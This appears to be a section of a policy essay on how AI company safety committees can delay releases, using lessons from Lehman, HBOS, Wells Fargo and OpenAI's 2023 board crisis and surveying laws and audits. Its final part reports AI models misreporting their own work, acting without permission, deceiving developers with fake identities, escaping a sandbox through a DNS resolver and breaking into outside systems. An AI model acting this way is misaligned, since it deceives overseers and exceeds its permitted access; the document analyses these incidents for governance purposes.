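American merger law offers a model for the rest of the timetable. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, and the government can extend the wait by demanding more information. A safety committee could similarly require the full test results ten working days before a release. The ten days would pause while the committee waited for a missing answer and start over if the company made an important change to the model. Any member, or the head of safety, should be able to call a meeting on two days' notice, because a chair close to management could otherwise decline to schedule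 one. Nobody has tested these periods, and a company might reasonably choose others.

A rule that treats the committee's silence as approval is riskier than one that requires its explicit consent. If a release can go ahead after ten days without an answer, the committee has to object within those ten days to stop it. Such a deadline may be necessary to keep members from blocking a model by staying away, but it is justified only if it pauses while members wait for answers to their questions.

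### Lehman's movable limit

Management can also change the standard that triggers a committee's powers without changing the powers themselves. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, did this repeatedly. Its main control was a "risk appetite limit", the amount of risk the bank thought it could take without endangering its target return. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), a study of the failure for the bankruptcy court, found that management told the board and the Securities and Exchange Commission that the limit was a real constraint while treating it as a "soft" guideline.

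Lehman raised the limit three times in about a year, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. In May 2007 it committed to buying into Archstone, a large property company, without asking the board first. The deal included a $2.3 billion stake that Lehman hoped to sell to other investors and left out of its risk calculation until August. Its risk managers said they were still looking for a stable way to measure the stake. With it included, Lehman would have been over the limit for much of the summer.

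The table compares what management told directors with Lehman's own figures.

| Date | Limit | What management told directors | What the figures showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19, 2007 | $3.3 billion | Average risk for the quarter was $2.6 billion | Risk was almost at the limit, even without Archstone |
| September 11, 2007 | $3.5 billion | Risk was within the limit | Risk was $97 million over |
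| October 15, 2007 | $3.5 billion | Average risk for the previous month was $3.7 billion | Risk that day was $4.27 billion |
| January 29, 2008 | $4 billion | Management recommended the new limit | The previous year's method would have given about $2.5 billion |

For the October meeting, the executive presenting the figures had the limit removed from the usual chart because he preferred to explain the excess in person. In January, management backdated the latest increase in the limit to December 3, which erased every breach since that date.

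Lehman also found it hard to cut back its lending once it wanted to. On May 31, 2007, Roger Nagioff, the new head of its bond and lending business, warned chief executive Richard Fuld that the bank had promised too many loans to heavily indebted companies. By the end of June, Nagioff had permission to cut these commitments from $36 billion to $20 billion by the end of the year. But between the warning and the slowdown in August, Lehman took on another $25.4 billion of them because so many deals were already under negotiation. Nagioff told Valukas that it took time to "stop the machine". An AI company that has spent months preparing a launch also has work underway that takes time to stop, which is another reason to involve the committee early.

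Valukas found no grounds to sue Lehman's directors or executives over this. The limits were internal rules, and Delaware law gives managers wide freedom to take business risks. Several directors said they would have liked to know more about the breaches, but none said it would have changed their views. Better reporting alone might not have saved Lehman, because no rule required its directors to act and they apparently had little wish to.

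### Safety frameworks that change near the threshold

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they can loosen them, as Lehman did with its risk limit. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

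The change may have been sensible, because it is very hard to protect a model from the engineers who work on it. Anthropic's policy also required the board to approve amendments, whereas Lehman's managers could exceed a limit without board approval. But a company invites suspicion when it decides a safeguard is unnecessary just before it would have to provide it, even if its reasons are good.

*Time* reported that the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped a much larger promise, to stop training more capable models if the company could not show beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told the magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

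OpenAI published its current *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, two months after saying its models were on the cusp of the High threshold in biology. In 2026 it had a Critical model, Astra, but had not published a standard for Critical models. A committee has little to enforce when the standard has just changed or does not exist yet.

A company should be able to change its framework whenever the committee consents, rather than having to keep it fixed for years, because the first versions were partly guesswork. But any model already in testing should be judged by both the old version and the new one, and the committee should see both results before it votes. Valukas's financial advisers made a similar comparison for Lehman after it failed. They applied the previous year's method to the 2008 limit and got $2.5 billion instead of $4 billion.

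### If a rival releases first

Anthropic's 2024 policy, like OpenAI's framework, contained a clause about less careful competitors. It let the company lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

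Strict safeguards on a model can still be useful when anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, though the argument that they mostly inconvenience honest customers has some force. The safeguarded model may be more capable or easier to use, and the rival may later fix or withdraw its own. If both models were weakly protected, an attacker would also have another one to try when the first refused.

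These clauses make a committee's delay less secure, because the case for it can weaken as soon as a competitor releases a comparable model. Suppose rivals release such models at random, once every six months on average. The chance of at least one release during a three-month delay is 1 − e^(−3/6), or 39%. Not all of these models would have weaker safeguards, but each would give management a reason to reconsider the delay.

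The clauses also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this by preventing two companies from undercutting each other in turn. But management would invoke the clause when it was losing customers and most wanted to believe that the extra risk was small. Management should therefore need the safety committee's consent to use it, even at a company where ordinary releases don't require that consent.

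### Paul Moore at HBOS

A company can also weaken a check by removing the person who carries it out. Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, for one year, 2004, before he lost his job. The bank failed in October 2008. The official account is *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the bank's supervisor, the Financial Services Authority.

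Moore told the supervisor that HBOS had dismissed him because he did his job well and had raised concerns. He complained especially that the retail division disliked being challenged. He told The Herald that chief executive James Crosby had personally fired him after he warned the board and its audit committee that the bank's business model was fundamentally flawed. HBOS called his departure a redundancy, but Moore argued that it could not have been one because the regulator required the bank to fill the job. Crosby has contradicted Moore's account.

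The bank hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG interviewed 28 people and reported in April 2005 that poor relationships with senior colleagues were a key reason for Moore's departure. It said it had seen no evidence that he lost his job because he did it too well. The FCA and PRA later called the choice of KPMG inappropriate "even by the standards of the time", because it was the bank's auditor and Moore had been a partner there. However, they considered the investigation comprehensive, and Moore told them he had not objected to KPMG at the outset.

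After he left, HBOS put its risk department under Jo Dawson, who had overseen sales and was not a technical risk specialist. Crosby told the supervisor that she could use the job as "a launch pad for a more senior role". An officer who hopes for promotion into the business has a reason not to annoy the people running it. HBOS had three directors of risk between 2005 and 2008. In September 2005 the supervisor told Dawson that a key test of her department was whether it could get the bank's divisions "to stop doing things". By the summer of 2008 the supervisor had concluded that the department had been weak.

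Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority over Moore's accusations, as *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* reported. But keeping Moore would not necessarily have saved the bank. He had described his relations with every division except retail as good, and a parliamentary commission estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions alone would have made HBOS insolvent, according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013).

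HBOS also suggests that letting only the safety committee dismiss a head of safety may not be enough protection. The bank's outside directors would probably have voted to remove Moore, since they criticized him so strongly that KPMG regarded the case against him as largely incontestable. The committee should therefore hear from the head of safety in person and get a report from an investigator whom that person has accepted. Both should happen before the head of safety leaves, whereas at HBOS the investigation began after Moore had gone.

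### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board can also have clear legal power, use it correctly and still have its decision reversed. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as board chair. The nonprofit controlled the company, and the investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

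Three days later, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and was willing to hire their colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. By November 22, the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

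No court overturned Altman's dismissal, and the directors could have stood by it, but nearly all the staff might have left. Microsoft's job offer made it easy for employees to leave. Employees also had money at stake in Altman's return, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors weakened their position by saying little about their reasons, so staff could not check the accusation against a leader they knew.

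Few engineers would resign over six more weeks of testing, which is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. But the committee ultimately relies on the Foundation's right to replace the commercial company's directors. The same kind of power failed in 2023, and employees and investors might well resist it again.

A committee can prepare for this by telling staff and investors in advance that it will sometimes delay a model, and by having investors acknowledge that in their contracts. When it orders a delay, it should explain the reason to employees the same day, in as much detail as security allows. The staff who tested the model are probably its most useful allies, since their colleagues are more likely to believe them than a director they have never met. If a committee has already delayed two or three minor releases without a fuss, a more important delay will be less of a shock.

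### Are binding rules too rigid?

Lehman's managers trusted their own judgment of the market more than a formula, and AI executives can argue with better reason for judgment over fixed thresholds, because nobody knows exactly which test results predict real harm. A threshold written in 2025 might stop a harmless model in 2027 and let a dangerous one through. Staff may also avoid running a test if they know a bad result would automatically delay the release.

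This argument is strong against fixing the standard in advance, but much weaker against fixing the procedure. A rule can require the committee to receive the results ten days before a release and vote on them, while leaving its members to decide whether an alarming score matters. There should be an exception for urgent security repairs, since waiting for a vote could leave customers using a model with a known flaw. The exception should cover only the repair, because management could otherwise avoid a vote on any new model by saying it includes one.

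Whether uncertainty justifies a delay depends partly on what further testing is likely to find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would do $5 billion of damage, and that two more weeks of testing would cost $100 million. If the tests would catch half of such flaws in time to fix them, the expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × $5 billion = $250 million, and the delay is worthwhile. If they would catch only one in ten, the expected saving is $50 million, which is less than the testing would cost. A committee that orders a delay should therefore say what it expects to learn and when it will vote again. Management then knows what it has to do to get the model released, and members have to admit it if the extra tests find nothing.

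## Laws, regulators and auditors behind the committee

A committee's decision is more likely to hold if someone outside the company will ask why management ignored it. At a large bank, that is the supervisor, a government agency that examines the bank and can restrict its business. No American agency does the same job for AI companies. They have a voluntary accord with the White House and are subject to a few new laws, and OpenAI also has agreements with two state attorneys general.

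### How a supervisor backs a risk committee

The Federal Reserve has teams of examiners who monitor the largest US banks all year. They read internal reports and committee minutes, interview staff, and test whether controls work. When they find a problem, they describe it in writing as a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank has to reply with a plan and a deadline for fixing it, and the examiners later check whether it kept to both.

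Most of this happens in private, but the pressure rises if a bank doesn't fix the problem. A poor governance rating can prevent the bank from buying other companies. After that, the Federal Reserve can issue a public order, fine the bank, or remove executives.

Suppose a risk committee objects that a lending unit is growing faster than its controls can handle. The head of the unit might prefer to ignore a few part-time directors, but the objection is in the minutes, and an examiner who reads them can turn it into a finding with a deadline. Management would usually rather settle the matter with its own directors than explain it to the government, so the committee has some influence even without formal power over the unit.

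Supervisors do not always press hard enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. The bank chairs told Stulz and colleagues that supervisors can also take up much of a committee's time. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. This may free some time for committees, but examiners may also ask less about whether management listens to a committee, since that is largely a question of procedure.

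### The growth cap on Wells Fargo

In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo, then one of the three largest US banks, $185 million because employees trying to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank later estimated that there could be as many as 3.5 million such accounts.

The fine was tiny for a bank of that size. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve went much further and barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The agency explained in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that the bank had pursued growth without managing all its important risks. Its weak risk management had kept serious problems from reaching the board.

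The Federal Reserve aimed much of this action at the directors. It made each of them sign the order and wrote to them that the board had not met the Fed's expectations. It also sent critical letters to the former chief executive and the former lead independent director. Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors by the end of the year, three of them by April. In *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, the law firm Paul, Weiss called the action unprecedented and noted that the order did not require those replacements.

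In 2018, Wells Fargo had 60 days to submit plans for better board oversight and risk management. The cap would stay until the Federal Reserve had approved the plans and the bank had carried them out. Outside reviewers would check the work.

The cap covered $1.95 trillion in assets. Wells Fargo estimated that it would reduce profit by $300 million to $400 million in 2018 (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). The bank had earned about $22 billion in 2017, so the estimated first-year cost was less than 2% of that profit. But the cost of a growth cap increases the longer it lasts. A bank that could otherwise have grown by 5% a year would have been about 40% larger after seven years (1.05^7 ≈ 1.41).

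The Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. A bank can pay a fine without fixing its governance, but the cap stayed until the governance improved. It also gave every manager who wanted to expand a reason to care whether the board was getting proper reports.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises Wells Fargo's main bank, later found that it had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices in January 2010 and had not followed them up properly. The cap came eight years later. Supervisors seem to be better at forcing a bank to repair its governance after a scandal than at noticing that the governance is broken.

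A regulator could similarly bar an AI company from releasing a more capable model until its safety committee was getting full test results. This would be milder than closing the company, since existing products could stay on sale, just as Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans. No American agency has the power to impose such a ban. A presidential order from June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models, but it does not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of a release, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

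### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document that asks companies to set up four layers of controls and audits.

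The accord had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies and a government task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) listed them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Timetable by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
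| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee and receive reports from the staff running the controls and from the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

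None of the four layers gives the committee power over a release. The text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* requires the committee to "oversee and receive reports" but does not cover approving, delaying or stopping a model.

A committee that wants the power to delay a release can best base its case on the duty to ensure that problems get fixed. Members could reasonably argue that they can't ensure a repair if management may release the model first. But management could easily answer that the accord doesn't require repairs before release. A company could release a model in March, repair it in June, and claim to have kept its promise.

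The December statement was, if anything, weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance with the accord. The committee would be checking whether the company has kept a promise, not deciding whether a model is ready, and it could do that check well without seeing a test result.

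The accord covers training as well as deployment, so reports to the committee should begin before a model is finished rather than with a briefing in launch week. At a company such as Meta, whose 2025 framework described no safety committee, the fourth layer also creates a group of directors who will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told about a problem.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Pascal's objection is hard to answer if banks are any guide, since adding a committee under a federal law did little to reduce their risk, and the accord is not even a law.

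The accord also has defenders outside the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledged that it left questions open. Mark Zuckerberg presented it as a start, and the companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation that September, so the realistic alternative to a voluntary accord was probably no federal agreement.

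The government can still put informal pressure on companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described a task force, at work by mid-October, that told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". A company that depends on government contracts or goodwill may well listen. But this pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, and the administration also wants American companies to expand quickly, so a safety committee can't count on White House support.

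### Who hires the auditor

Under the accord, companies are to hire their outside auditors by the end of December, a month before the target for the committee's first meeting to review compliance. So unless a company already has a suitable committee, management will presumably choose the auditor, set its fee, and decide what it may look at.

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting the managers who bought those other services. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required a listed company's audit committee, rather than its management, to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The law also bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and a separate board inspects the auditors' work.

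The AI accord contains no such rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that it does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could help design a company's safety controls and then certify that they work. Or it could accept a narrow assignment that leaves out the biggest risks, and customers might read its favorable report as approval of the whole system. The criticism is right, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business if companies had to use accredited assessors. Enron is a good example of what she fears.

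Even a fully independent auditor might not assess what a committee needs to know to decide on a release. The accord's test is whether controls are "operating as intended". A filter meant to screen every conversation for requests about biological weapons might run on all of them, as designed, but catch only 60% of the dangerous ones. An auditor could truthfully report that this control is operating as intended. The committee needs to know that the filter misses the other 40%, and finding that out takes people who know how to attack a model.

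Desai wants assessments to combine both skills. She cites a new service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests are much better than annual ones, but a fast-moving company could still finish a whole release between two tests. OpenAI, for example, released two important models in 75 days in the fall of 2026.

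An outside opinion would support a committee far more if the company needed it before a release. Listed companies must include an auditor's report in their annual accounts, so a dissatisfied auditor can delay the filing. AI auditors have no deadline, and no release depends on their work. A safety committee could change this by refusing to vote until it has the auditor's findings, at least at a company with a consent rule. The committee should also take over the auditor's contract at its first meeting. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, and this is much easier if the auditors work for the board.

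Technical staff at a Commerce Department center that evaluates AI models could do some of this checking, but their independence is now in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company could more easily dismiss the center's warning as political, and a committee would have more reason to question a reassuring result.

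### Two attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI's safety committee has backing that no other AI company's committee has. State attorneys general protect the assets of charities, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general not to object when it wanted to restructure. In October 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object in exchange for commitments.

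O'Brien reported that the central commitment in OpenAI's agreements is that safety and security decisions must come before financial considerations. The agreements also support the committee's power to halt a release. The California document names only two people, Bonta and Kolter, and naming Kolter makes it awkward for OpenAI to replace him quietly with someone more agreeable.

The agreements matter mostly because OpenAI made them with two attorneys general, who can take it to court. If management released a model that the committee had ordered it to hold back, OpenAI would be breaking its commitment to them. An ordinary company that ignored its safety committee would be breaking only its own rules, which its board could rewrite. Members of OpenAI's committee can also contact an attorney general's office if management refuses to listen, and a call from that office to management might settle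 the dispute without a lawsuit.

However, neither attorney general has a permanent team of examiners inside OpenAI, so they will probably hear about a problem from the committee, an employee or a newspaper. A launch can happen well before they decide what to do. They are also elected officials with many other cases, and their successors may be less interested. No public dispute has yet tested the commitments. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in 2025 that they could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could turn out to be just words on paper.

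### California, New York and the European Union

The main duties in California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house, and how its internal governance ensures that these reviews happen.

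The law does not require a safety committee or give anyone the right to refuse a release. A company could comply by explaining that the chief executive decides everything. But companies must follow their own frameworks, so a company whose published framework requires the committee's consent would break state law if it released a model without the committee's vote. Adding that requirement is an easy way to strengthen a committee, though the legal duty may also give companies a reason to write vaguely. OpenAI's 2026 framework, for instance, gives the committee only "oversight". A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

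SB 53 may do more to get warnings to a company's leaders. It requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. The law also bans retaliation against the safety staff. A quarterly summary could arrive after the launch it concerns, so a safety committee should ask to see urgent reports immediately.

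New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with disclosure rules close to California's. The legislature's original version, from June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a safety committee could have cited that ban in any argument about a launch. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that replaced the ban with the disclosure rules. The act also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Because that department already supervises banks, the office could in time become the closest thing in America to a supervisor of AI companies.

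The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it.

The safety chapter draws heavily on how banks organize risk management. A company must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it all works. The code suggests a board committee for the oversight role, and it requires the company to give each group enough staff, money, information and computing power. A committee could cite that requirement in a budget dispute. Companies also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks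 acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Begins January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
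| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials stop a model? | No | No | The European Commission can have a company restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The fines differ greatly in size. In an earlier example, a delay cost a company $60 million a month, or about $2 million a day. California's largest fine for a single violation would equal the cost of half a day of that delay, so on its own it gives management little reason to wait. At a company with $30 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $900 million, or the cost of about 15 months of that delay.

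The European Commission does not approve models in advance, so it can't delay a first release the way a consent rule can. But it can demand documents, and a company that overruled its safety committee would have trouble explaining why it considered the risks acceptable when its own directors did not. A company could put off that explanation by releasing the model in America before Europe, but this would expose American users to the risk the committee had objected to.

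The state laws may not last, because some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state rules on AI. For now, the state laws are the only US laws aimed directly at how the largest developers govern these risks.

### When directors ignore a warning

Company law also backs the committee, because shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee the company. The leading case in Delaware concerned Caremark, a health-care company that prosecutors had accused of paying doctors for referrals. In 1996 the court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of serious problems. Later cases settled that directors can be liable if they never tried to set up such a system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

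Plaintiffs rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgment. But a director who acts in bad faith breaches the duty of loyalty, and a company can't excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for that.

Marchand v. Barnhill made the duty more demanding in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It said food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food, and that the company's compliance with routine health regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

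Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue the directors, relying on allegations that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received safety information only when management chose to provide it. The complaint also alleged that after the first crash, directors treated the matter largely as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurance that the plane was safe. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

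OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and a court could well decide that model safety is as central to them as food safety was to Blue Bell. If so, a board with no way to learn of dangerous test results would be taking a legal risk. In 2023 a Delaware court ruled that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility, so a head of safety who knew of a serious warning and did nothing could also be liable.

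The law is better at making companies create committees than at making the committees strong. Blue Bell and Boeing had no committee for the main danger in their business. A company that sets one up, gives it reports and keeps minutes has a good defense against the claim that it never tried to oversee that danger, even if the committee can't delay anything. This may be one reason to expect that AI companies will keep the fourth promise in the accord and that some will do little more.

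The second kind of claim is more useful to a committee that wants a delay. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about the security of its models months before one of the models broke into Hugging Face. The account does not show that directors knew. Directors who received such a warning in writing and deliberately did nothing would be in a much worse position than directors who had misjudged a difficult test.

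Delaware courts have mostly used the duty where a company broke the law or ignored safety regulation, and they are reluctant to punish directors for taking a lawful business risk. In 2009, for example, a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored warning signs about the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. Until recently there was hardly any law on AI safety to break. SB 53 changes that a little. A company that violates its own framework now violates a statute, and directors who knowingly allow it are more exposed. Violating the accord does not expose directors in the same way, because breaking a voluntary promise is not illegal.

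The suits also belong to the company, so any money goes to it rather than to people harmed by a model. Shareholders will see little point in suing unless the company itself has lost a lot. A lawsuit is too slow to delay an imminent launch, as Boeing's directors settled three years after the first crash. The threat of one can only make directors consider the consequences over the next few years before they vote.

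Members of a safety committee can use this even where they cannot halt a release. If they believe a model is unsafe, they can send the full board a written objection that identifies the test results, the likely harm and the missing safeguard, and ask the board to record its answer in the minutes. The other directors can overrule them, but each would have to do so in writing, knowing that a court may read the reasons. The objection should be specific, because a committee that sends the same general warning before every launch gives the board an excuse to ignore it.

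## What the record of delayed releases shows

AI companies have held back several models over safety. In the best-known cases, staff or executives found the problem, the company announced the decision, and no board committee had a visible role. OpenAI's committee has asked for delays in private, but outsiders know little about what happened next.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. It dropped the plan on September 28 because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

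The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. These faults are worse together, because a user who can't trust the model's account of its work may not notice that it acted without permission.

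Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, while the headline of AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called it a cancellation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) used neither word and wrote that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model.

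OpenAI gave up on Astra 6.1 and turned to making future models safer. But it kept much of the work, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on November 5, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. Customers who would have had a new Astra in October waited roughly two to seven weeks longer.

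Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, publicly explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain is part of management, and NPR's report does not mention the board's safety committee. Yet *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report from earlier that month, described the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, management may have dropped GPT-6.1 before it came to a committee vote, or the committee may have objected in private. Paul Christiano had joined the committee 19 days earlier, which could easily be a coincidence.

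A committee with the final say also shares responsibility for what the company does release. On the day OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1, the UK AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. But Jackson quotes one of the institute's researchers saying that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

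This makes GPT-6.1's comparison with its predecessor less reassuring, because a new model can do better than the last one and still be unsafe if the last one should not have been released.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models three days before it dropped GPT-6.1. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the cause. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access was working on a search task when it found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot.

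According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. No board committee can meet that quickly, but it can require beforehand that the automatic shutdown pass a test, and decide afterward whether training may restart.

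OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It promised to resume only after checking that it had closed the gap and testing its defenses with more attacks of its own. It planned to start a new training run rather than continue training the model that had escaped. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company said on October 23 that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. The pause had lasted up to four weeks from its announcement.

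It was the second pause in three months. OpenAI had stopped for two weeks in late July after its agents broke into Hugging Face, then announced better security in August. The September escape suggests OpenAI had restarted before its defenses were good enough. An outside check on the decision to restart might have helped, but testers missed the DNS gap in August and could have reassured a committee as easily as they reassured management.

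Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced its September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down, which makes it harder to tell why OpenAI paused. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. That is sensible, but such pauses are voluntary, so the company can also decide against them.

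### Anthropic's restrictions and waiting periods

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix security flaws in important software. The company considered the model too good at hacking for a general release. Restricting access is also a useful option for a safety committee, because members who are reluctant to block a model altogether may be willing to limit who gets it.

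Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei announced three measures:

- Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
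- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

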